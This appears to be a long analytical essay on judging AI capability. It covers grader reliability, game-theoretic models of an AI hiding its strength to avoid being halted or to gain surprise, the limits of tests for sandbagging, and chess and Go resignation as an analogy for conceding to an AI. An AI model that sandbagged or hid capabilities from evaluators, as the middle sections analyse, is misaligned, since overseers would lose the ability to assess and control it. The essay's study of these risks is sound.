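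A grader has to make fewer mistakes than the model it grades, or its mistakes will dominate the result. Suppose a grader catches 95% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones, and the model is wrong 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader rejects 19 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. Most of its rejections are mistaken, and the model seems to be wrong 6.8% of the time. People who know the grader's error rates can calculate the true rate of 2%. But if they believe it rejects 6% of right answers instead of 5%, they will get 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

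To know those rates, people have to test the grader on questions they have the answers to, and then hope that it is equally reliable on harder ones. Go players don't have to hope, because every game ends in a result that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. Over thousands of games, they can see whether positions to which a program gives an 80% chance of winning are won about 80% of the time. No such record exists for judgements about research strategy, or about who would win a conflict.

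Blind spots that the two systems share are harder to deal with. Kellin Pelrine's ring trick worked against both KataGo and Leela Zero, which had different developers. If someone had used either program to evaluate his game against the other, it might well have shown the machine winning until shortly before it lost. Language models have learned from much of the same text, so one may mark another's mistake as correct because it would have made the same one.

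An AI that people use to check claims can also be out of date. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude was asked, the day after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample. The announcement was probably too recent to be in its training data. Someone who had asked Claude to judge Alpöge's announcement, and had not looked at the map, might have concluded that the announcement was false.

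This matters less when the AI only has to find something that people can then check. An automated analysis led Chandra and colleagues to two ambiguous questions in their own test, and they could confirm the ambiguity by reading the questions. The adversary that beat KataGo would have been no use for commenting on games, but Pelrine could confirm the flaw it found by exploiting that flaw himself.

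## Would a stronger AI show its strength or hide it?

Most measurements in the earlier sections assume that the AI is doing its best. Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game ruled out a gap above about 795 Elo points only because AlphaGo was trying to win. If AlphaGo had been able and motivated to lose on purpose, the game would have put no upper limit on its strength.

A side that knows its own strength often has a reason to misstate it. Fearon thinks this is why rational opponents who disagree about their chances of winning can't just tell each other what they know and settle. Each wants to avoid a fight but also wants a better deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter later challenges, or hide it if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

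### Claims and proofs

Claiming to be strong achieves little, because a weak side can make the same claim. In an earlier example, a strong AI would accept no less than 0.85 of the stake, while a weak one would accept 0.45. If humans offered 0.85 to any AI that called itself strong, a weak AI would call itself strong too, and humans would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon proves this more generally. If the speaker loses nothing by making a statement, and the listener doesn't choose among demands at random, the listener will demand the same thing whatever the speaker says.

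The same problem affects statements about willingness to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A claim of strength is believable when the side making it also does something that a weaker side couldn't or wouldn't do. States mobilise troops or sign alliances to make their claims believable, and Fearon points out that these steps can raise the risk of war. A rising state may even start a war to prove that it is stronger than others think. An AI has safer options. It can win a supervised match or solve a problem that somebody else chose, which a weaker AI couldn't do.

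If strength is easy to prove, others can infer weakness from silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains an example in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong and can publish proof when it is. The AI always publishes the proof when the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away. An attacker who sees no proof can therefore infer that the defender is weak.

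We can't conclude that an AI is incapable of impressive results just because it never produces any, unless strength is easy to prove and the AI is trying to look strong.

### What a demonstration gives away

In 1904 Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing how it planned to win. Japan would have gained if the Russians had known how good its army was, but they had no reason to believe its statements about this. If Japan had revealed its plan to convince them, Russia could then have prepared for the attack.

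*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the same dilemma for military abilities that work only while the enemy doesn't understand them. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. When a spy ring told the Soviets anyway, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. Such an ability can't deter anyone while it is secret. If its owner only claims to have it, the opponent probably won't believe the claim, and if its owner demonstrates it, the opponent can start working on a defence.

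Green and Long suggest that governments consider how unique an ability is and how easily the opponent could counter it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways of getting such information, and the Soviets would probably be slow to change their procedures. By contrast, an alleged American programme for disrupting Soviet command systems stayed secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), likewise concludes that states are more likely to reveal an ability if they may be able to duplicate it and the adversary may be unable to counter it.

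A chess engine can play a million games in public and remain just as hard to beat, because its strength comes from general skill that people can't acquire by reading the games. Kellin Pelrine's ring trick against KataGo can stop working once it is known, because developers can train a program to resist any one attack. An AI with broad skill could therefore show it safely, but an AI that planned to win through one unknown flaw in human computer networks would have to keep the flaw secret. People might then learn from its public results that it was stronger, and perhaps by how much, without learning how it would win.

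A stronger AI could also show what an ability achieves while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure can lead a rival to waste money on defences against something it only half understands. This approach is easier for an AI than for an air force. The Jacobian counterexample proved that an AI could solve the problem but revealed almost nothing about how it had done so.

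Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favours the middle course, noting that a weapon kept completely secret gets little realistic practice and may fail when its owner needs it. An AI could partly avoid this problem by practising against simulated people, as Leela's odds bots did.

Holmes also recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck. American ships were better but looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull. An AI that wanted people to recognise its strength would likewise have to choose feats that impress people, which may not be the ones that matter in a conflict.

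### Pretending to be weak

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and the US government had to judge whether China would intervene. China had issued threats, but the Americans saw none of the preparations they expected from a country about to fight. In late November, their commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. China had secretly moved in over 300,000 troops, who counter-attacked and broke the UN offensive.

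China had wanted to deter the advance. Its secrecy removed that chance but gave it the advantage of surprise. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) explains such behaviour with a model in which a strong side wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if bargaining fails.

Suppose that an AI demands a share of the stake and humans either accept or fight. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before, but humans can mobilise first, which reduces their payoff by another 0.15. A strong AI would win with probability 0.90 against unprepared humans and 0.60 against mobilised ones. A weak AI would win with probability 0.50 against unprepared humans and 0.45 against mobilised ones. Mobilising is therefore worthwhile only against a strong AI, and humans who fight should mobilise first if they put the chance that the AI is strong above 40%.

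Suppose humans start at 60%. Slantchev's formulas then give an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. A weak AI always demands 0.76, and humans accept. A strong AI poses as weak 44% of the time by also demanding 0.76. Otherwise it demands 0.85, the most that humans would give up if they were sure it was strong. Humans refuse that demand about 26% of the time and fight fully mobilised. If they always accepted it, a weak AI would demand 0.85 too. The strong AI gets 0.76 on average from either demand.

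Humans who hear the modest demand should lower their estimate of the probability that the AI is strong from 60% to 40%, but they should not conclude that it is weak. With other numbers, a strong AI would rather fight than live with the modest terms. It then makes the modest demand only if humans might refuse it, because it hopes to fight them while they are unprepared.

Lowering the cost of preparation reduces this kind of deception. If preparing costs 0.10 instead of 0.15, humans prepare at a lower level of suspicion, and a strong AI poses as weak only 17% of the time. But it then makes the large demand more often, and humans refuse it more often, so the overall chance of war rises from about 9% to 20%. Humans still do better on average, because both of the AI's possible demands are smaller. Slantchev also finds that a strong side pretends less often when it would gain more from surprise,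 because its opponent then prepares at a lower level of suspicion.

An AI may have another reason to hide, which states seldom face, because people might be able to stop its development. Mohseni considers what happens if humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. Call the value that the AI puts on continuing *V*, and the chance that an evaluation detects its concealment η. Hiding pays whenever it costs the AI less than

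(1 − η) × *V*.

Even if evaluators detect 90% of attempts to hide strength, an AI gains by hiding as long as it loses less by doing so than a tenth of what continuing is worth to it. This result assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common. If they were, humans would presumably distrust ordinary-looking AIs too. The result also applies to well-intentioned AIs, so concealment alone is not evidence of bad intentions. Researchers have found that current models sometimes underperform on purpose.

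Commercial pressure gives an AI a reason to show its strength, because developers and customers tend to abandon a model that looks weak. A rival might replace an AI that hid too much of its ability.

The balance between these motives may also change as an AI grows stronger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI weaker than humans would have reason to hide goals that conflict with theirs, and that any deal with it might last only until it could take over. An AI may hide its strength for a similar reason. It gains by looking weak while people can still halt it, but once they can't, it may gain by showing its strength, because they might then concede without a fight. In that case, people would find out how strong it was too late for the information to help them.

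### What a test can prove

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out what a test could establish about an AI that people suspect of hiding its strength. In his theory, Mahran describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. If two inputs look the same to an agent, it has to answer both in the same way. This applies to both the evaluator and the *examinee*, the agent that takes the test.

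An examinee can tell apart four cards, coloured light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue, but the evaluator notices only colour, not shade. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the evaluator shows a card, asks for one that looks the same, and accepts any card that looks the same to the evaluator. The examinee can pass and hide that it sees shades by always returning the light card of the right colour. The table shows how two different evaluators would grade these answers.

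| Card shown | Card returned | Evaluator who sees only colour | Evaluator who sees colour and shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light red | Light red | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dark red | Light red | Accepts | Rejects |
| Light blue | Light blue | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dark blue | Light blue | Accepts | Rejects |

The evaluator who sees only colour learns only that the examinee can tell red from blue, because an examinee that really can't see shades could give the same four answers.

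If the roles are reversed, the evaluator sees all four cards as different and the examinee sees only colour. Light red and dark red look the same to the examinee, so it returns the same card for both. That card can match only one of them, and the examinee fails once the evaluator has tried both. Guessing at random gives it at most a 1 in 4 chance of getting both right. If the evaluator shows each card three times, the chance of getting them all right is at most 1 in 64.

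Mahran proves this in general. An examinee that makes every distinction its evaluator makes can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. It can also behave exactly like an agent that sees no more than the evaluator does. An examinee that confuses two inputs the evaluator can tell apart fails once the evaluator has tested it on both.

A false claim to have an ability is easier to refute than a false claim to lack one. If an examinee falsely claims that it can tell light red from dark red, an evaluator who sees shades can refute the claim with two cards. If it falsely claims that it can't, it can avoid being caught by always returning the light card. An agent with no sense of shade could do the same, so the examinee's answers don't prove its claim false.

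A sharper evaluator doesn't solve this. The evaluator in the last column of the table rejects both answers to the dark cards, but still can't tell whether the examinee is unable to see shades or is pretending. Treating failure as a sign of pretence would also be a mistake. An honest examinee that confuses two of the evaluator's classes fails when the evaluator tests everything, while an examinee that sees more than the evaluator but pretends to be its equal never fails.

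METR's time horizons have the same weakness. A model that fails every task that takes a person longer than a day might have a horizon of less than a day, or it might be able to do a month's work and be failing on purpose. Its failures set an upper limit on its ability only if it was trying, but its successes show a minimum ability even if it was holding back, provided that nobody helped it.

### How far the theory reaches

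The theory concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is much less than skill. A photocopier passes every echo test because it returns exactly what it receives, but it can't play chess. Skill does require telling some inputs apart. A chess player who can't tell two positions apart will make the same move in both, and if no move is right in both, that move will be wrong in at least one of them.

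The guarantee that a weaker examinee will fail also assumes that the evaluator tests every case. If the evaluator in the card example showed only the light cards, an examinee that couldn't see shades could return light cards and pass. An evaluator can easily try all four cards, but nobody can test every position in Go or every situation in a conflict.

Mahran also assumes that the examinee has no memory, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. Many AI agents remember earlier questions and may change their answers because of them. The theory treats two inputs as either distinguishable or not, but real agents may notice a difference only some of the time.

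Finally, the proof shows that a suitable way of answering exists, but not that an AI could work it out. Returning the light card is trivial, but to play a thousand chess games exactly like a particular club player, an AI would have to find that player's move in every position, which no current program comes close to doing. The theory implies that tests of an AI's answers can't rule out that it is hiding its strength, but it doesn't predict that an AI would try to do so.

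### Catching a pretender

An AI pretending to be weaker than it is would probably do so imperfectly. It would have to know how a truly weaker agent behaves, including which mistakes that agent makes, and the chess programs showed that this takes data about the weaker agent as well as strength. It would also have to avoid slips, because one success too unlikely to be luck would show that it was stronger than it claimed. If an AI accidentally shows its full ability in one out of every 1,000 tasks, and the slips are independent, it has a 95% chance of slipping at least once in 3,000 tasks.

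Odd mistakes are weaker evidence of hidden strength than unexpected successes. They show that the AI differs from the weak agent people had in mind, but an honest, unusual agent might make the same mistakes. Humans of equal rating often choose different moves, so an AI posing as a club player would only have to stay within the range of what club players do, without matching any particular person.

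Evidence that the AI can't influence is more useful. Suppose an AI writes its own reports of what it did overnight, while an electricity meter records how much power its computers used. If it spent the night training a stronger copy of itself, it can't credibly report that it was idle, because the meter would show heavy use. But it could report an authorised simulation that used the same amount of power. Mahran proves that such an AI can hide a difference only if every source outside its control misses it. This requires that the evaluator check the sources against one another and that the AI be unable to disturb those outside its control. In this example, people would need a record that distinguishes training from simulation.

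An AI's explanation of itself isn't independent evidence, because the AI writes that too. Researchers can also look for an ability in the AI's internal states, which helps to the extent that the AI can't shape what they see. But failing to find the ability proves that it is absent only if the search method preserves all the relevant information.

Additional evaluators help only if they notice something that the existing ones miss. In the card example, ten evaluators who see only colour are no better than one, but one who sees colour and another who sees only shade can together distinguish all four cards. Several AI systems that learned from much the same text may miss the same things, like the ten evaluators who see only colour.

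If an AI imitates a weaker one perfectly and leaves no evidence outside its control, observing it can't reveal its limits. People can still try to reduce what it gains by hiding. Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt an AI on its capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to look weak. Punishing concealment would also discourage hiding, but people would need evidence of concealment beyond failed tests, or they would mostly punish AIs that really are weak.

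## When do outmatched players resign, and would people concede to an AI?

A weaker side eventually has to decide whether to keep fighting, whatever it learns about its opponent. Chess and Go players face this decision in most of the games they lose, and their resignations are some of the best evidence of how people behave when they think they are beaten.

### What a sensible resignation requires

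A player should resign when the chance of saving the game is too small to justify the effort of playing on. There are two ways to save a game that looks lost. The position may not really be lost, and the player may find the defence. Or it may be lost, but the opponent may fail to win it. Call *u* the chance that the position is not really lost, *f* the chance that the player then finds the defence, and *e* the chance that the opponent lets a won game slip. Then

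chance of saving the game = *u* × *f* + (1 − *u*) × *e*.

Suppose a grandmaster facing another grandmaster puts *u* at 2%, *f* at 50% and *e* at 2%. The chance of saving the game is about 3%, so resigning is reasonable. A beginner facing another beginner might put *u* at 20%, *f* at 30% and *e* at 25%. That gives a 26% chance, so the beginner should play on.

Resigning therefore makes sense only when the loser can see that the position is lost and the winner is good enough to finish the game. In *Keeping the king upright*, the English grandmaster Jon Speelman (2025) writes that a beginner who is losing has no need to resign, and may be wrong to, because beginners find it so hard to turn an advantage into a win.

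If this reasoning is right, weak players should resign late when they play each other, and everyone should resign earlier against a stronger opponent, who is less likely to make a mistake. In the extreme case, this absurdly implies that a beginner playing Stockfish should resign before making a move, because they have practically no chance from the start. People who play an engine usually want something other than a win, such as practice or fun. Some people apparently do resign before moving against human opponents, since a user in the Lichess thread *When Should You Resign?* complained about it.

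### How often people save lost games

Coulombe (2021) measured how often players come back from bad positions, using 146,840 Lichess games that one side won. The players in each game were rated within 100 points of each other, and Stockfish had evaluated every move. The table shows how often White still won after falling behind by a given amount.

| How far White fell behind, according to Stockfish | Games White won |
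|---|---|
| Less than a pawn | almost 45% |
| More than a pawn | under 35% |
| A piece | under 25% |
| A queen or more | about 12.5% |
| Facing forced checkmate | about 7% |

Some of these wins came only because the opponent ran out of time. But games that White resigned count as losses, so people who played on did better than the table suggests. This is partly because others had already resigned the most hopeless positions.

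After falling a queen behind, White won about 25% of games against opponents rated in the 800s, but only about 10% against opponents rated above 1500. *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, an article on Lichess, similarly reports that weak and strong players score about the same from level positions, but strong players are better at converting winning positions and avoiding defeat in losing ones.

Whether a one-in-eight chance is worth pursuing depends on what the player wants. A new game against an equal opponent leaves a player's rating unchanged on average, while rescuing a losing game raises it, so someone who cares only about rating should never resign. Another user in the Lichess thread objected that this means wasting seven games to win one. A player who wants as many wins per hour as possible, and who wins half of all new games, should play on with a one-in-eight chance only if finishing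 the game takes less than a quarter as long as playing a new one.

The same deficit is much worse against a stronger opponent. *How Lost is a Losing Position?* cites an estimate by the data scientist Chris Goldammer that 100 rating points are worth about 0.59 pawns. By that estimate, a player one pawn behind against an opponent rated 400 points higher is as badly off as a player 3.4 pawns behind against an equal.

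### Who actually resigns

Moudřík, Baudiš and Neruda (2015), in *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes*, expected weak players to resign late. They write that many play lost games to the end, either because they count the score badly or because they hope their opponent will blunder. Professionals resign, and may consider it rude to play on.

The researchers did not test this directly, but they used game results to predict the ranks of players on the Go server KGS. Guessing the average rank for everyone gave a typical error of 7.5 ranks. Knowing how often a player won and lost by resignation or by counting reduced the error only to 6.8, compared with 2.8 for knowing which patterns of stones the player favoured. So a player's resignations reveal little about their strength.

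A larger study seems to contradict both predictions. In *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, Purohit and Srivastava (2026) analysed slow Lichess games from 2020, in which each player had at least 30 minutes. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how various factors change the rate at which players resign from one move to the next. Among the 218 players in the main analysis, the rate of resigning was 13% lower for each step up in a player's rating on the model's scale. They also report a 23% lower rate for each step by which the opponent was stronger. Both results held in three further analyses with other definitions and samples, the largest of about 14,000 players.

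Purohit and Srivastava suggest that people may play on against strong opponents to learn from them, or because they think resigning is disrespectful. They asked players for their reasons but got no answers.

Their results may conflict less with the predictions than they seem to. The analysis includes games the player won, and hardly anybody resigns a winning position. The main version also leaves out draws, losses on time and games that ended in or close to checkmate, so nearly all the remaining losses are resignations. Anything that helps a player lose less often therefore looks like persistence. The article describes the rating variable as the difference "between the player and the opponent". If this means the player's rating minus the opponent's, the 23% figure shows only that people resign less against weaker opponents, whom they usually beat.

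The measurement also starts at the first move, and strong players usually take longer to reach a lost position. A better test would count how many moves players of different strengths make between first reaching a lost position and resigning.

People also resign for reasons unrelated to their chances. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports an experiment in which players of unfamiliar games surrendered more often when the game was less fun. How much the game favoured one side made less difference. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presents a program that predicts human behaviour partly from the clock. Its predictions of resignation were right 29% of the time, and it caught 45% of actual resignations. This is far better than chance, since players resigned in only about 0.5% of cases, but the program still can't reliably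 predict when someone will resign.

### How programs decide to resign

DeepMind set AlphaGo to resign when even its best move gave it less than an estimated 10% chance of winning. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists all five of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol in Seoul as ending in resignation, four by Lee and one by AlphaGo.

A resignation threshold relies on the program's estimate of its chance of winning, and a resigned game can't show whether that estimate was right. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, it let the program resign practice games it seemed sure to lose, to save computing time. But it switched off resignation in 10% of practice games and had the program play those to the end, which showed how often a side that would have resigned went on to win. The training system then adjusted the threshold automatically to keep that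 share below 5%.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a stricter version for a chess program. False resignations do extra harm during training because they teach the program that positions it could have drawn or won are lost. The developers therefore play 20% of games to the end, and count a resignation as false if the side that would have resigned draws or wins. They allow a threshold only after at least 100 test cases and with 95% confidence that no more than 2.5% of resignations are false. By the formula used earlier for losing streaks, meeting this standard would take at least 119 cases, even with no false resignations. The observed error rate still rose above 2.5% at times.

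*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes another safeguard, used in test games between versions of the Go program KataGo. A game ends early only if both versions have put the losing side's chance of winning below 5% for five turns in a row, so a single bad estimate can't end it.

But two versions of the same program can share a blind spot. If the adversary behind the ring attack had used KataGo's overconfident estimates to decide when to resign, it would have given up games it was about to win. Practice games reveal a false resignation only if the practice opponent can exploit that blind spot. The estimates also assume an equally strong opponent, so AlphaGo's rule would have made it resign games against a club player that it could easily have won.

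People have no such number, so they have to infer their chances from the board, the opponent's reputation and sometimes the opponent's behaviour. They could copy DeepMind's method by deciding in advance to play every tenth game that looks lost to the end. Otherwise, someone who resigns too early finds out only if somebody analyses the position afterwards.

### Kasparov resigns a drawn game

Garry Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, which made the kinds of mistakes he expected from a computer. In the second game he chose a closed position, which computers were supposed to play badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him. On its 45th move it attacked his queen with a rook. Kasparov resigned because exchanging queens would have lost.

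Schaeffer and Plaat recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Kasparov resigned a game that chess players on the internet soon found was a draw. A chess column in The Independent gave the moves. Kasparov could have moved his queen deep into White's position, let Deep Blue take a bishop, made a quiet rook move, and then checked the white king endlessly, drawing by *perpetual check*. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and admitted that he had missed it. He later said that he had never resigned a drawn position before.

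The draw is slightly less certain than most accounts suggest. The Independent mentions that one computer found an improvement for White, though further analysis found an answer to it. In the forum thread *Deep Blue*, one participant argued that a different move would have kept some practical chances for White. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position "possibly drawn", and none of the three sources considers it clearly lost.

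Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½. If Kasparov had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. The later results might also have been different, because Kasparov said he never recovered from that game.

### Did Kasparov trust the machine too much?

Kasparov's own account is the best evidence that he did. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, reports that he said at the press conference after the match that Deep Blue had played so brilliantly he assumed it would not have allowed a perpetual check. A week later he was still praising its 37th move, a bishop move that passed up an immediate gain. Schaeffer and Plaat quote him as saying that it showed "a very human sense of danger".

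Kasparov had inferred from one deep bishop move that Deep Blue would not miss anything else, and Schaeffer and Plaat explain why this didn't follow. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on that move instead of its usual three, and everything that mattered was within the number of moves it could look ahead. The perpetual check that would have drawn the game was slightly beyond that, so the same search method missed it.

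A popular story dates Kasparov's belief to the first game, in which Deep Blue allegedly made a strange move because of a bug and he took it for superior intelligence. Whether or not the story is true, he went into the second game sure that he knew the machine's weaknesses, and by the end he thought it would not overlook a perpetual check. Opinion about AlphaGo changed similarly after Lee Sedol's first two defeats.

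However, Kasparov gave his explanation after he had lost, when he was also hinting that IBM had cheated, and crediting an opponent's brilliance is a flattering way to excuse an oversight. Schaeffer and Plaat suggest more simply that he didn't want to prolong the humiliation. Another column in The Independent likewise describes Deep Blue's play as demoralising. The draw was also hard to find, and a player who hasn't seen a defence can resign without any special trust in the opponent, so Kasparov's belief probably mattered mainly because it made him stop looking for one.

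Players make the same mistake against people. Speelman describes an online game in which Hikaru Nakamura resigned a winning position against Magnus Carlsen after a few seconds' thought, with about three minutes left on his clock. Nakamura later called this "the Carlsen effect". Carlsen had not seen the winning reply either. Speelman thinks that if Carlsen had seen it, he might have hesitated before moving, and Nakamura would have noticed even online. Nakamura reasonably took Carlsen's quick move as a sign of confidence, but that confidence was mistaken. An AI that controls how fast it replies could give the same impression on purpose.

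These stories don't show that strong players usually resign too early. If the game against Deep Blue was Kasparov's first false resignation, and he had resigned more than twenty games in his career, his error rate was below the 5% that DeepMind allowed AlphaGo Zero. He may have made others that nobody discovered, but the only way to avoid them completely is to play every lost game to the end.

### What people would give up by conceding to an AI

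Resigning a chess game scores the same as being checkmated, so a player who continues risks only time. In a war, the side that fights and loses is worse off than if it had conceded at the start. Suppose humans have a 5% chance of winning, and fighting would do them harm equal to a tenth of the value of what is at stake. In Fearon's bargaining model, a fight is then worth −0.05 to them, so even poor terms are better. A chess player with the same 5% chance and time to spare should play on. People who were as stubborn in a conflict with an AI as the most stubborn chess players are would fight when they should settle.

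On the other hand, a chess player who resigns can start another game. Purohit and Srivastava found that people who resigned again soon after an earlier resignation tended to play more than usual over the next week. People who handed control to an AI might never get it back, so they have a reason to wait if they could learn that the AI is weaker than it looks. But if the AI is still getting stronger, the terms it offers may get worse while they wait.

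Chess players also don't need to trust each other after a resignation, since the rules fix the result. Conceding to an AI would mean accepting terms that the AI could later break. Suppose outright victory is worth 1 to humans and they have a 20% chance of it, so that fighting is worth 0.10 after subtracting the damage it would do, and the AI offers them a deal worth 0.15. If a broken promise would leave them with nothing, they should accept only if they think the AI is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. When Kasparov resigned to Deep Blue, he had to trust only its ability. People who conceded to an AI would also have to trust its honesty, and evidence that it is very capable doesn't show that it would keep a promise.

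The AI would have a similar problem with people. *MAD Chairs* (2025) discusses a game in which players compete for too few chairs, and how stronger players could persuade weaker ones to resign. One idea is a lottery in which each player's chance depends on estimated skill. This leaves open why the losers would step aside. The paper's example is a job market in which robots with superhuman skill apply for the same jobs as people.

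Chess players can also see every piece, and Kasparov and Deep Blue still both misjudged a position. People in a conflict with an AI might not know which computers, factories or allies it controlled.

### When many people have to agree

A chess player can resign alone, but humanity would have to concede through governments and other groups whose members disagree about their chances. There is a small parallel in the online game Heroes of Newerth, where two teams of five fight each other and a team can concede only by agreement. According to *Analysis of player's in-game performance vs rating* (Caplar, Suznjevic and Matijasevic, 2013), teams can concede after 15 minutes, and after 30 minutes four votes are enough. Many games end at almost exactly these two times, which suggests that some teams wanted to stop earlier.

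The voting rule can matter as much as the position. Suppose each player independently has an 80% chance of thinking the game is lost. All five will agree 33% of the time, and at least four will agree 74%. Real teammates influence one another, though, and some refuse to concede just to annoy the others. Games between highly rated players are shorter, and Caplar and colleagues suggest this may be partly because experienced players recognise a lost game sooner and tell their teammates.

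In a conflict with an AI, humans would have no agreed voting rule, and a group that lost a vote could keep fighting. The AI might then refuse to offer anyone good terms, because no government could promise that everybody would stop.

We therefore can't infer from resignations in games at what odds people would concede to an AI, but resignations suggest some mistakes people might make. People who can't follow a conflict may recognise defeat late, when they have less left to bargain with. They may also assume after one brilliant move that the AI has no weaknesses, and give up something they could have kept. People also stop or continue partly out of boredom, pride or low morale, so an AI could not safely conclude that people who refused to concede expected to win.
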